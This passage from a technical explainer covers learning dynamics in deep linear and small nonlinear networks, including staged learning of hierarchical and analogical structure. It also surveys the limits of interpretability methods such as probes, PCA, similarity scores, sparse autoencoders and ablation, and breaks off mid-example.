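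The experimenters chose the properties, which determined the hierarchy. In *Extending the Rogers and McClelland Model of Semantic Cognition*, Gureckis calls this a well-known limitation and describes a newer version that works from raw pixels. Rumelhart's network did learn to turn a list of separate facts into item codes that reflected the hierarchy, starting with the broadest distinctions.

### Splitting a table of facts into modes

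Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, found equations for this order of learning by simplifying the network until they could solve it exactly. They removed the relation input, so that the network receives only an item and outputs all its properties together. They also made the units linear, so that each one outputs its total input. The result is a *deep linear network*. If $x$ is the one-hot vector for an item, and $W^1$ and $W^2$ are the weights into and out of the hidden layer, the output is $\hat y = W^2W^1x$. The hidden layer changes how the network learns but adds nothing to what it can compute, since a single weight matrix equal to $W^2W^1$ would give the same outputs.

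Four items and seven properties are enough to illustrate the theory. The canary, salmon, oak and rose all grow. The two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. These facts form a table of ones and zeros with a row for each property and a column for each item. For one-hot inputs, this table equals the correlation between inputs and outputs, up to a constant factor.

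*Singular value decomposition* splits any such table into a sum of simpler ones, called *modes*. Each mode has a pattern over the items, a pattern over the properties, and a *singular value* that gives its strength. The first mode accounts for as much of the table as a single mode can, and each later mode accounts for as much as possible of what is left, until the sum reproduces the table exactly. In the animal–plant mode, for instance, the item pattern is positive for the canary and salmon and negative for the oak and rose, and the property pattern is positive for moving and negative for having roots.

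In this example the strengths follow from counting shared properties. Each item has three properties and shares two of them with the other member of its category and one with each item in the other category. The sum is 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7 for a pattern that treats all four items alike, 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3 for the contrast between animals and plants, and 3 − 2 = 1 for the contrast between two members of one category. The singular values are the square roots of these sums: $\sqrt7 \approx 2.65$ for the mode that all living things share, $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$ for animals against plants, and 1 each for canary against salmon and oak against rose.

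### How quickly a network learns each mode

Saxe and colleagues assumed that the weights start small and random, that each training step is small, and that the inputs are uncorrelated, as one-hot items are. Under these conditions each mode grows independently of the others. If $a$ is the strength that the network has given a mode so far and $s$ is its full strength in the data, the growth follows

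$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=2a(s-a),\qquad a(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/a_0},$$

where $a_0$ is the strength at the start and $\tau$ sets the time scale. The factor $s-a$ is the part of the mode still to be learned. The factor $a$ is there because the correction to each layer's weights depends on the weights in the other layer, so a mode that is weak in both grows slowly. The result is an S-shaped curve, with a long flat start, a fast rise and a levelling off at $s$. A mode that starts at a small value $\varepsilon$ comes within $\varepsilon$ of its full strength at about

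$$t=\frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}.$$

The network first learns what all the items share, then the categories, then the individuals. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the mode that all living things share takes $\ln(2646)/2.65 \approx 3.0\,\tau$ to learn, the animal–plant mode takes about $4.3\,\tau$, and the two modes that separate individuals take $6.9\,\tau$. If every sweep presents each item once, $\tau$ is 1 divided by the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 0.01 these times are about 300, 430 and 690 sweeps.

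The hidden layer causes this order. A network without one follows $\tau\,db/dt = s-b$, where $b$ is the learned strength, and takes $\tau\ln(s/\varepsilon)$ to learn a mode. For the same modes, this is $7.9\tau$, $7.5\tau$ and $6.9\tau$, so the network learns them all at nearly the same time. With a hidden layer, smaller starting weights lengthen the flat stretch before each rise and make the rise look more like a sudden jump.

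The table shows the network's outputs if each stage finished before the next began.

| Modes learned so far | Oak grows | Oak moves | Canary flies | Salmon flies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All living things | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| + animals against plants | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| + canary against salmon | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At first the network's output for every item is the average of all four items' properties. Its output for the canary and the salmon then becomes the average of the two animals' properties. If these stages were separate, the output for "salmon flies" would rise from 0 to 0.5 and fall back, although no training example paired a salmon with flying. Because the stages overlap, the output peaks at about 0.38 for $\varepsilon = 0.001$, at roughly $2.6\,\tau$. Saxe and colleagues compared such errors to some children's belief that worms have bones, which the children cannot have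 learned from any worm. Rogers and McClelland's nonlinear network made a similar error when it temporarily attributed leaves to the pine. According to the theory, a network without a hidden layer never makes these errors, because each of its outputs moves steadily towards the right value.

In the theory, an item's hidden code has, apart from a rotation, one coordinate for each mode, equal to the item's value in that mode's pattern multiplied by $\sqrt{a}$. The canary and the salmon therefore have identical codes until the mode that separates them starts to grow. The codes affect how far the network generalises. Suppose an experimenter teaches the network that the canary has a new property, changing only the weights from the hidden layer to that property's output unit. The output for another item is then the dot product of its code with the canary's, divided by the squared length of the canary's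 code. After the first stage, the new property carries over fully to all four items. After the second, it carries over fully to the salmon but only at 0.21 to the oak. At the end of training, it carries over at 0.37 to the salmon and 0.14 to the oak. Children's guesses about which other things share a new property also become narrower with age.

In the equations, the order in which the network learns distinctions depends only on their singular values, not on how broad the categories are. In a hierarchy where each category's members inherit their properties from a common ancestor, the broadest distinctions have the largest singular values. But when intermediate categories such as birds and fish are strongly opposed to each other, the distinction between them can have the largest singular value, and the network then learns it before the wider category. Rogers and McClelland found a similar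 dependence on the data in a nonlinear network trained more often on facts about appearance than on other facts. It first grouped items by colour, such as yellow or red, and only later reorganised its codes into birds, fish, trees and flowers.

Some categories are too weak to learn at all. Saxe and colleagues considered $K_o$ items that tend to share $K_f$ properties within a world of $N_o$ items and $N_f$ properties. A member of the category has each shared property with probability $p$, and the background rate is $q$. The network can find the category only if

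$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\cdot\frac{K_oK_f}{\sqrt{N_oN_f}}>1.$$

In a world of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, 40 items that share 40 properties give a value of about 1.26 when the first factor is 1, so the network can learn a category that covers 4% of the items. The network isn't told which properties define the category, so it has to find the items and the properties together. It does this by strengthening both patterns of a mode at once.

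The rotation in the theory may help explain why, in replications of Hinton's network, nationality had a unit to itself in one run and was spread over three units in another. Two linear networks that start from different small random weights develop very different activity in their individual units but nearly the same similarities between items. If the starting weights are large, even the similarities can differ between networks that give the same answers. Braun (2025) points out more generally that networks with different internal structures can compute the same function, even when they are deep linear networks. Sigmoid units respond differently along different directions, so they do not allow every rotation, but a linear network gives no reason to expect one feature per unit.

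### Two families with no one in common

One-hot inputs for the English and the Italians have no overlap, and neither do the correct answers. A linear theory driven by correlations therefore has a problem with the analogy between the families. If the relation inputs are also separate, the table of correlations consists of two identical blocks, one for each family, with zeros everywhere else:

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}B&0\\0&B\end{pmatrix}.$$

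Every mode of $B$ then appears twice in $\Sigma$ with the same strength, once for the English and once for the Italians. Because the strengths are equal, each pair can equivalently be written as one mode that gives counterparts the same values and another that gives them opposite values. A linear network that starts from small weights learns both modes. In its final codes, the similarity between Christopher and Roberto from the first mode exactly cancels the dissimilarity from the second, so the dot product of their codes is 0, as it was for their one-hot inputs.

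Networks with nonlinear units can nonetheless find such analogies. Critics had argued that these networks could not handle abstract or relational structure, and Rogers and McClelland (2008), in *A simple model from a powerful framework that spans levels of analysis*, responded with simulations in which the networks did so. To find out why, Lampinen, Hsu and McClelland (2017), in *Analogies Emerge from Learning Dynamics in Neural Networks*, reduced the family trees to a much smaller problem. The inputs are the letters R, L, ρ and λ, and the outputs are the letters that each can follow. R can follow P and D, L can follow P and S, and the Greek letters repeat this pattern with π, δ and σ. The two alphabets share no inputs or outputs, only a layer of four hidden units.

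Their network had a single nonlinearity, a rectifier at the output that replaces negative totals with 0. By about 75 sweeps, it gave each output its average value over all inputs. By about 140, it separated Latin from Greek, so that both R and L produced 1 for P and 0.5 for D and S. A linear network learned in much the same way up to this point. Both networks then began to extract the analogy, so that R also slightly affected the Greek outputs.

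This cross-talk appears in the linear network, even though the correct answers contain none, because the weight changes that cause it remove more error than they add. Suppose that, through its random starting weights, a hidden unit responds positively to R and ρ and negatively to L and λ. Each training step then strengthens its effect on both alphabets. If the outputs for R move from 0.5 to 0.6 for D and from 0.5 to 0.4 for S, while two Greek outputs each gain an error of 0.1, the squared error falls from 0.50 to 0.34. The growth curve also gives a rough account of the cross-talk. When two modes have equal strength, the one that happens to start larger grows first. A tenfold head start puts it ahead by about $1.15\,\tau/s$, and until the other mode catches up, the network treats the alphabets as partly alike or partly opposite.

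In the linear network the cross-talk then died away, because any Greek activity for a Latin input counts as an error. In the rectified network it usually stayed. For the input R, the totals for P, D and S were about 1, 1 and 0, and the totals for π, δ and σ were about 0, 0 and −1, which is the same pattern lowered by 1. The rectifier turns the −1 into 0, so the Greek outputs are correct and produce no error, and training does not remove the shared pattern. Hinton's training procedure may have had a similar effect, because it treated any activity below 0.2 as correct for a unit that should be off. That would fit the slight activation of the right person's counterpart in the other family.

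Lampinen and colleagues also showed that the shared solution is simpler. Once each output's average has been subtracted, the linear solution needs three modes: Latin against Greek, R against L, and ρ against λ. The shared solution merges the last two, so it needs only two modes. In their tests, a nonlinear network needed only two hidden units, while a linear one needed three. This resembles Hinton's six person units, where one unit mostly carried nationality and others served both families. A narrow layer can force a network to share features, but sharing was also common without that pressure, appearing in about 75% of runs with four hidden units, by a threshold the researchers chose.

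They then returned to the family trees, with changes that made the analogy harder to find. Each family had its own relation inputs, as if one used "uncle" and the other "zio", and the network had one hidden layer of 12 units. They trained it from 100 different random starts and split the first layer's input–output mapping into modes. For each mode, they compared the weights for the English inputs with those for the corresponding Italian inputs, and checked the match against 1,000 random reorderings. The median run had four modes with a significant match, and every run had at least one. If modes had matched only by chance, 5% of the time, 54% of runs would have had none.

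The networks also found an analogy that Hinton did not mention. If one tree is flipped from left to right and the sexes are swapped, all its facts still hold. Christopher then corresponds to Andrew's wife Christine, or to her Italian counterpart, and Colin to Charlotte. With separate relation inputs, nothing in the data makes the ordinary match better than the flipped one, and the networks found both about equally often. The median run had six modes that matched one analogy or the other, and runs often seemed to contain parts of both. Hinton's network used the same relation inputs for both families, such as a single unit for has-father. This favoured the ordinary match, so the inputs supplied some of the correspondence that the network appeared to discover. Lampinen and colleagues showed that networks can find an analogy without this help, but they measured only similarity between weights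 and did not report whether the analogy improved answers to held-out queries.

### Beyond linear networks

A deep linear network could not have learned Hinton's task, because it can only add a contribution from the person to one from the relation. Saxe and colleagues wrote that their model barely touches the range of human knowledge. They listed context-dependent computation and the binding of items to roles among the abilities it lacks, and both matter for relational facts. The evidence that the theory describes Rumelhart's nonlinear network is also limited. It is mainly a close resemblance between a simulated map of how the item codes move apart and a map derived from the equations.

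Gated deep linear networks extend the linear model while keeping most of its mathematics. An abstract on World Wide's *shared representations* page, which carries notices of research talks, describes how their pathways switch on or off, so the network can compute nonlinear functions even though each pathway is linear. According to the abstract, learning becomes a race between pathways, with a built-in bias towards shared representations. This is probably because a pathway used for both families receives corrections from both sets of facts and so grows faster than one that serves a single family. If so, the network would favour shared features even when the two families have equal strengths.

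Transformers, which use attention heads to select information from other positions in the input, also learn in stages in some simplified settings. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) analysed a simple attention model that activates one head at a time. Each new head learns the most prominent feature that the model has not yet learned, and the error plateaus for long periods between abrupt drops. At each plateau the model is near a *saddle point*, where the error surface is almost flat but still has a way down. Moving from one saddle point to the next is known as saddle-to-saddle dynamics, and the standard example is a deep linear network learning its modes one by one.

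The order in which a network learns features depends on the training method as well as the data. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) confirmed that ordinary gradient descent, in the limit of very small steps, makes deep linear networks grow along one principal direction at a time. A simplified form of Muon, an optimiser that evens out the size of an update across directions, removed this bias, along with linear attention's tendency to train one head at a time. Under such an optimiser, a strong mode no longer has the head start that the learning-time formula gives it, so hierarchical facts alone don't guarantee that a network learns general distinctions before specific ones.

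Researchers have proved stage-by-stage learning only in restricted cases. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists linear networks and two-layer nonlinear networks with particular training data, and describes the full course of training in deeper networks as an open problem. Gradual changes can also produce a sudden jump in performance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites experiments in which many attention heads gradually acquired the same copying behaviour, and performance rose sharply only because their contributions added up. It describes a connection between saddle-to-saddle dynamics and the specialisation of heads in realistic transformers as possible but not established.

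*Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe, 2025) gives a more detailed account of what a transformer learns at each stage. In its task, Alchemy, each world has eight stones at the corners of a cube. Potions move a stone along an edge to a neighbouring corner, and they come in pairs with opposite effects. The input lists example moves from one world, followed by another move whose result the network has to predict. The network has four layers and about 2 million weights, and it chooses among the 108 stones that can occur across all worlds. In the main experiment, the examples left out every move made by one pair of potions, which splits the cube into two unconnected halves. A query about one of the missing potions tests whether the network can match up the halves.

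Saha and colleagues divided each correct answer into three parts: choosing a stone from the current world, choosing one from the correct half, and choosing the exact stone within that half. The network first learned to stay within the current world, between about 20 and 100 sweeps. Unexpectedly, by about sweep 240 it could pick the exact stone within the correct half, while its choice of half was still no better than chance. It learned to choose the correct half only between about 220 and 320 sweeps.

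The network's choice of half temporarily got worse because of a shortcut in the data. Each stone has a reward value, and neighbouring stones have predictable rewards, so the network could identify a stone's neighbours without knowing the whole cube. Two of a stone's three neighbours are in the wrong half, so as the network learned to choose neighbours, it chose the wrong half more often. This resembles the case where a network briefly treats a salmon as able to fly, since in both cases a regularity that lowers the total error makes some answers worse for a while. The researchers tested the explanation by hiding the reward values from trained networks. When they hid all of them, accuracy fell below 10%, which shows that the networks depended on the values.

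The Alchemy network works out rules from examples in its input. Its weights do not store facts about particular stones, whereas the weights of Hinton's network store facts about Colin. When the examples showed single moves and the queries asked for sequences of two to five, the Alchemy network learned each stage at about the same time regardless of sequence length. When the examples showed only the results of sequences and the queries asked for single moves, longer sequences delayed the later stages, and the network had trouble recovering the individual steps.

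## Methods for reading a hidden layer, and how each can mislead

Hinton found his features by looking at a drawing of one network's weights, and later networks did not all arrange them in the same way. Researchers now have several methods that rely less on visual inspection. Most start from a table of activities with one row for each input and one column for each hidden unit. For the person units of the 1986 network, this table would have 24 rows and 6 columns. The methods compute different things from the table, so they tend to miss different features.

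### Drawing the weights

A drawing like Hinton's, now known as a *Hinton diagram*, works best on the first hidden layer of a network with one-hot inputs, where each weight comes from the input unit for one person. In higher layers the weights come from other hidden units, so a reader has to interpret those units first.

Even in the first layer, the diagram is not enough to determine what a unit does if it leaves out the bias. Suppose a sigmoid unit has a weight of 4 from Arthur and 8 from Christopher. With no bias, its activity is 0.98 for Arthur and almost exactly 1 for Christopher, so it hardly distinguishes them. With a bias of −6, its activity is 0.12 for Arthur and 0.88 for Christopher, so it separates them clearly.

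The diagram also leaves out what later layers do with the unit. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, list several ways to alter a network's hidden layer without altering any of its outputs. One is to reorder the units. Another, in a network of rectified units, is to double a unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones. A third is to split a unit into two copies that each have half the outgoing weights, and a fourth is to add a unit whose outgoing weights are all 0. The added unit can have any incoming weights, so it could show a perfect generation pattern in the diagram without affecting any answer.

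Linear networks allow even more freedom. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weights into and out of the hidden layer, then $W_2W_1=(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)$ for any invertible matrix $Q$. The matrix $Q$ can rotate, stretch or skew the hidden codes, and the next layer undoes the change. Braun and colleagues found a network that gave every right answer even though its hidden codes for a set of items formed the shape of an elephant. They then reshaped the activities of a rectified network, trained to recognise handwritten digits, for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing its predicted digit for any training image.

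Ordinary training does not usually produce hidden-layer codes unrelated to the task. Among the two-layer linear networks that solve a given task, those with the smallest sum of squared weights all have the same hidden-layer similarities between items, and the training data determine these similarities. Weight decay, which Hinton used, favours small weights and so favours codes that reflect the task. Requiring the network to tolerate small random errors in the weights has a similar effect. Requiring good generalisation does not, since Braun and colleagues proved that these linear networks can have low error on new data even when their codes reflect nothing about the task.

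### Clusters and principal components

Hierarchical clustering measures the distance between every pair of codes, joins the two closest into a group, and keeps joining the closest pair of codes or groups until a single tree contains them all. The tree is easy to read, but the procedure produces one for any table of numbers, even random ones. A tree that groups grandparents together is meaningful only if random codes seldom produce a similar tree.

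*Principal component analysis* subtracts the average code from every code and finds the direction in which the centred codes vary most, called the first component. Each later component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. This is equivalent to a singular value decomposition of the centred table. Researchers usually plot the codes on the first two components, which gives a two-dimensional picture of a layer of any width.

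Treating the features with the most variance in the picture as the most important can mislead, because variance doesn't determine how much a feature influences the next layer. Suppose nationality moves three units between −1 and +1, and another feature moves a fourth unit between −0.5 and +0.5. If the two are independent, nationality contributes 3 to the variance and the other feature contributes 0.25, or about 8% of the total. The next layer can still give both features equal influence by using larger weights from the fourth unit.

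### One easy feature and one hard one

To test how far variance and importance can diverge, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks whose correct computation they knew in advance. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The network had four layers and two separate outputs:

$$f_{\text{easy}}=A,\qquad f_{\text{hard}}=(W+X+Y+Z)\bmod 2.$$

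The easy feature copied one input. The hard feature was 1 if an odd number of four other inputs were on. The remaining 27 inputs were noise. The two features were statistically independent, and each mattered for exactly one output, so neither was more important to the task. The trained network computed both perfectly on a held-out test set.

Lampinen and colleagues then examined the last hidden layer, from which the two outputs read their answers. They measured the share of variance that each feature explains by predicting the code from the feature. For a two-valued feature, the best linear prediction is the average code of the inputs that share its value. If $\phi(I)$ is the centred code for input $I$ and $\hat\phi_f(I)$ the prediction from feature $f$, the share is

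$$R_f^2=1-\frac{\sum_I\lVert\phi(I)-\hat\phi_f(I)\rVert^2}{\sum_I\lVert\phi(I)\rVert^2}.$$

They fitted the predictions on one set of inputs and computed the share on another. In their follow-up paper, *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) put the easy feature's share at over 50% and the hard feature's at around 5%.

On the first two principal components, the codes formed two distinct clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the hard feature had no visible effect. From this plot alone, a reader would conclude that the network only copies one input. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only these two components, the network still computed the easy feature perfectly, but its answers on the hard one fell to chance and stayed there until they kept at least four components. In networks trained on more easy features, the hard feature appeared in even later components.

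The order of learning explains part of the imbalance. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, but that feature's variance kept growing long afterwards, and it grew fastest while the network was getting better at the hard feature. Training on the hard feature first reduced the imbalance, though the easy feature still dominated.

The rest of the explanation is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For two inputs, it can compute "exactly one is on" as "at least one is on, but not both" or as "the first is on without the second, or the second without the first". Each way produces different intermediate codes. Lampinen and colleagues therefore measured the variance due to any of the 16 patterns of the four relevant inputs, not just to the final odd-or-even value. The gap vanished only when they both used this broader measure and trained the hard feature first.

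They also checked that the small share of variance affected the network's answers. For each feature, they took the difference between its two predicted codes and added or subtracted multiples of it while the network ran. Moving the codes along the hard feature's direction reversed the hard answers and affected the easy ones only when the change was extremely large. Moving them along the easy feature's direction affected only the easy answers. Reversing the hard answers took a smaller change because the codes for that feature's two values were closer together.

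The imbalance is common but not universal. Rarer features also had less variance, as did features that a transformer output later. In image networks trained to classify one object and determine whether two others matched, the matching relation explained less variance than the simple properties in the last image-processing layer, though the difference was very small just before the output. But some combinations of training methods slightly favoured the hard feature, and one type of image network represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. A feature's variance is therefore a poor guide to its importance, even when the usual direction of the bias is known.

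The features Hinton named in the family-tree network are broad, and they do not obviously explain how the network excludes Colin's mother from the list of his aunts. Whatever does explain it may account for little of the variance in the central layer, so neither a plot nor a look at the most active units would reveal it. In the follow-up paper, even the units most responsive to the hard feature tended to carry a stronger signal about the easy one, so a person labelling units one at a time would probably have named them after the easy feature.

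### Linear probes

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a network's activities $h$. The researcher supplies the labels, such as whether a person belongs to the oldest generation. Training then finds weights $w$ and a number $b$ so that, as far as possible, $w\cdot h+b$ is positive for the oldest generation and negative for everyone else. The results are an accuracy and a direction $w$ in the space of activities. Training the probe does not change the network.

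Because a probe can use large weights, it can find features with little variance. It can only look for features that a researcher thought to label, though, and with enough hidden units it can fit any labels whatever. The information theorist Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how many labellings a flat boundary can fit. In the form that *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) gives for boundaries with a free threshold, $N$ points in $n$ dimensions allow at most

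$$2\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{N-1}{i}$$

separable two-way labellings. The points reach this maximum if they are in *general position*, which roughly means that no three lie on a line, no four in a plane, and so on.

For 24 people and six units, the sum is 1 + 23 + 253 + 1,771 + 8,855 + 33,649 + 100,947 = 145,499, and twice that is 290,998. The number of possible labellings is $2^{24}$ = 16,777,216.

| Hidden units | Labellings of 24 people that a linear probe can fit | Share |
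|---|---|---|
| 6 | 290,998 | 1.7% |
| 11 | 8,388,608 | 50% |
| 16 | 16,486,218 | 98.3% |
| 23 or more | 16,777,216 | 100% |

In Hinton's six-unit layer, a probe that picked out the oldest generation without error would be some evidence, because only about one in 58 arbitrary labellings allows a perfect fit. That evidence would be weaker if the researcher had tried dozens of properties and reported the ones that worked. In a layer of 23 or more units, a perfect fit on all 24 people proves nothing, since the probe could fit random labels equally well. Even a probe on the 24 one-hot person inputs, which encode no similarities between people, can learn everyone's generation by giving each person a separate weight.

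Learned codes are rarely in general position, which reduces the number of labellings a probe can produce. If Colin and Charlotte have identical codes, for instance, no probe can give them different labels. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) extended Cover's count to such cases in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*. They found that for data made up of low-dimensional pieces, most labellings become impossible once the number of points exceeds twice the smallest number of dimensions that any one piece spans. Under Cover's assumption of general position, the threshold is twice the number of dimensions available. A layer's width can therefore overstate a probe's ability to fit arbitrary labels, so it is safest to measure that ability directly.

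A probe can be tested on people whose labels it has not seen. In the family trees, though, Roberto's code differs from Christopher's mainly in nationality, so a probe trained on Roberto will probably be right about Christopher without having learned anything general. A researcher should hold out both people in such a pair, or train the probe on one family and test it on the other. A probe that always predicts "middle generation" is right for 12 of the 24 people, so a probe for generation has to score above 50%, not just above the one third expected from random guessing.

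Another check is to train the same kind of probe on meaningless labels. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed such *control tasks* in 2019, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines their measure, selectivity, as the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. A probe that gets 95% on generation and 93% on shuffled generations has a selectivity of 2 points, and most of its success comes from its own flexibility. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports probes that pass this check easily. The probes were trained to read the running state in networks that track parity, nested brackets or the rearrangement of three objects. Probes for parity and brackets reached about 100%, while probes on shuffled labels stayed at baselines of 50% and 24%. The weakest real probe, for rearrangements in a transformer, scored 94% against a baseline of 18%.

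A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one with good controls. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), it shows only that the property is not linearly readable at that layer. In the experiment with easy and hard features, the inputs fully determine the hard feature, which is whether a sum is odd or even, but no flat boundary separates the two cases. A nonlinear probe could find the feature there, but a flexible enough probe can recover any property computable from the input. Its success would show that the probe had learned to compute the feature, but not whether the network computes it too.

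### Comparing similarity matrices

A probe trained on one network seldom works on another, because the same feature may lie in a different direction. *Representational similarity analysis* compares two systems without matching their units. A researcher gives both systems the same items and, within each system, measures how different the codes are for every pair of items. If the items are 24 people, this gives 276 numbers per system. The correlation between the two lists of numbers is the similarity score. Rotating all of a system's codes together doesn't affect the score, because the distances between them stay the same. The two systems may also have layers of different widths. Neuroscientists often use the method to compare a network with a brain.

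The score is also biased towards high-variance features, because they contribute most to the distances. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on pairs of features and compared every network with every other. Two networks that both computed whether a sum was odd or even looked less similar to each other than to a network that only copied inputs, though ideally networks trained on the same two features should look most alike. Using the angle between codes instead of their distance gave much the same result. In the 2025 follow-up, a network trained on an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one trained on the easy feature alone and very different from one trained on the hard feature alone.

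A similarity score can also reflect the type of solution more than the task. Braun and colleagues moved linear networks through sets of weights that all solved the same task. The score held steady among networks with the smallest weights but fluctuated unpredictably when they allowed any solution. A linear probe that was ideal at the start also got much worse as the weights changed, although the network's outputs stayed the same.

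Another common score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two layers' full tables of dot products between codes, after subtracting the average code. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) computed CKA for random noise and found that it rises with the number of units, whereas representational similarity analysis stays near zero. By a rough calculation, the usual form of CKA is about $d/(d+n)$ for $n$ items and two unrelated layers of $d$ random units each. With 24 people, that is 0.2 for 6 units and 0.98 for 1,000. This happens because random codes in a very wide layer are almost at right angles to one another. Each item is then similar only to itself in both tables, so the two tables nearly match. Correcting the score for its chance level removes the effect.

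*Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that researchers can also correct both scores for factors unrelated to the task, and that a shared core remains after the correction. It cites a comparison across many networks in which the two scores correlated at only 0.64. A claim that two networks "represent the family alike" therefore needs the name of the score, its value for unrelated networks of the same width, and preferably a test that uses one network's codes in the other.

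### What an untrained network already contains

Random weights scramble the input but preserve some of its structure, so Lampinen and colleagues could read the easy feature from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. A probe with 98% accuracy on the trained network would therefore not be evidence of learning. The pkg.go.dev simulation of the family trees had the same problem in its central layer.

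A 2025 result shows how easily a more elaborate method, the *sparse autoencoder*, can mislead in the same way. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reproduce a layer's activities through a much wider layer in which only a few units are active at a time. Researchers hope that each of these units, called latents, will correspond to one concept. To score a latent, they have a language model describe what activates it, then test whether the description predicts where in a text the latent is active.

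Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this procedure on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, the trained and random models had similar scores, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. A control that gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred scored near chance, so the test does not give high scores to everything, but a high score is not enough to show that a model has learned anything about language.

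Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the random and trained models when they counted how many different words or word fragments activate each latent. Latents in the random models tended to respond to one or a few, while those in the trained model's later layers responded to a wider range, which would fit more abstract concepts. The random networks mostly passed on the identity of the word, and latents scored well on the test if they were easy to describe, even when the description was trivial.

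Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and instead fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 in tests that edited the model's behaviour. Randomising the network and randomising the autoencoder check different things, and a claim about learned concepts should pass both checks.

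### Information that is present and information that the network uses

All the methods so far describe what the weights or activities contain. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) stress that a successful probe does not show that the network uses the concept, and they recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses. For example, Colin's sex can be read from his one-hot input, but the rest of the 1986 network never needed it.

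Conversely, a system can in principle use information that no simple readout recovers. *Representation biases* gives the example of homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing with encrypted data without decrypting them. A system that worked this way would use information at every step that nobody without the key could find in its activities. Real networks are unlikely to do this, since encrypted computation is very slow.

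To show that a network uses a feature, researchers need a *causal intervention*, in which they change something inside the network and compare the resulting answers with a prediction. The simplest kind is *ablation*, which sets a unit's activity to 0. Another is *patching*, which replaces an activity with its value from a different input. Sharkey and colleagues describe patching activities from a prompt about the capital of Italy into one about the capital of France and checking whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. Researchers can also push activities along a direction, as in the experiment with easy and hard features, or exchange whole sets of weights between networks.

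Ablating a hidden unit by setting its activity to 0 can assign a value to the feature it encodes instead of removing it. If a sigmoid unit encodes generation on a scale from 0 to 1, setting it to 0 puts all 24 people in the generation at one extreme. If that is the youngest generation, the network may still answer queries about Colin, who belongs to it, but fail on queries about Christopher, who does not. Setting the unit to its average activity would instead place everyone near the middle generation. Either change may also give the later layers a combination of activities that never occurred in training, so a drop in accuracy may reflect that unfamiliar combination and not the loss of one feature.

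A feature may still matter even if ablating it has no effect. Weight decay can lead two units to share the same function, so removing either one may leave the network's answers unchanged. *Refit the Probe* makes a related point about directions in its subtitle, which calls single-direction ablation "not a necessity test". After one direction is removed, a newly trained probe may still find the feature in the remaining directions, and the network may still use it there.

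Removing single units can also miss how a network divides its tasks. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) tested for double dissociations, in which damage to one part impairs one task but not a second, and damage to another part does the opposite. Some networks trained on several cognitive tasks showed no double dissociations between units but clear ones between subspaces, which are sets of directions that each run across many units. In language models, the processing of grammar and meaning also separated by subspace, although the same units took part in both.

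Finally, researchers usually intervene on features that plots, probes or clusters have already revealed. According to Lampinen and colleagues, a successful intervention therefore strengthens the case for the chosen feature but does not rule out others. A strong intervention on one feature can even overwhelm the contribution of another and make the first look like the whole mechanism. As a working standard, Lampinen and colleagues call a pattern a representation only if researchers can reliably decode the information from it and changing the pattern changes the behaviour in the expected way.

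### Ablating every combination of units

Removing one unit at a time misses functions that several units share, and the obvious remedy is to remove every combination of units. Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025) did this in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, using a descendant of Rumelhart's network of living things. Their network learns 2,896 properties and has 350 animals and 36 types of question, which the paper calls tasks, compared with Rumelhart's eight items and four relations. They ablated the layer of 24 units that encodes the task.

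A *mask* lists which of the 24 units stay on and which go to 0, so there are $2^{24}$ masks, as many as there are ways to label 24 people. For each mask $m$ and task $t$, the researchers measured an accuracy $p_m$. An ordinary ablation study stops there. Nam and colleagues asked the question in reverse: if the network did the task correctly, which masks was it probably using? Starting from equal probabilities for all masks, they weighted each by its odds of success:

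$$P(m\mid t,\text{correct})=\frac{p_m/(1-p_m)}{\sum_{m'}p_{m'}/(1-p_{m'})}.$$

Using odds departs from the standard Bayesian formula, which would weight masks by $p_m$ itself. If only one unit matters, and accuracy is 0.95 with it and 0.50 without it, the odds are 19 and 1, so the unit is on with probability 0.95 given success. Weighting by accuracy would give only 0.66, close to the 0.50 for a unit that makes no difference.

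The importance of a unit is $1-H$, where $H$ is the entropy, in bits, of its on-or-off state given success. It is 0 if the unit's state makes no difference, and 1 if the unit must always be on or must always be off because it interferes. In the example, importance is 0.71 when computed from the odds and 0.07 when computed from plain accuracies.

The method can reveal shared jobs that single ablations hide. Suppose that either of two units is enough for the task:

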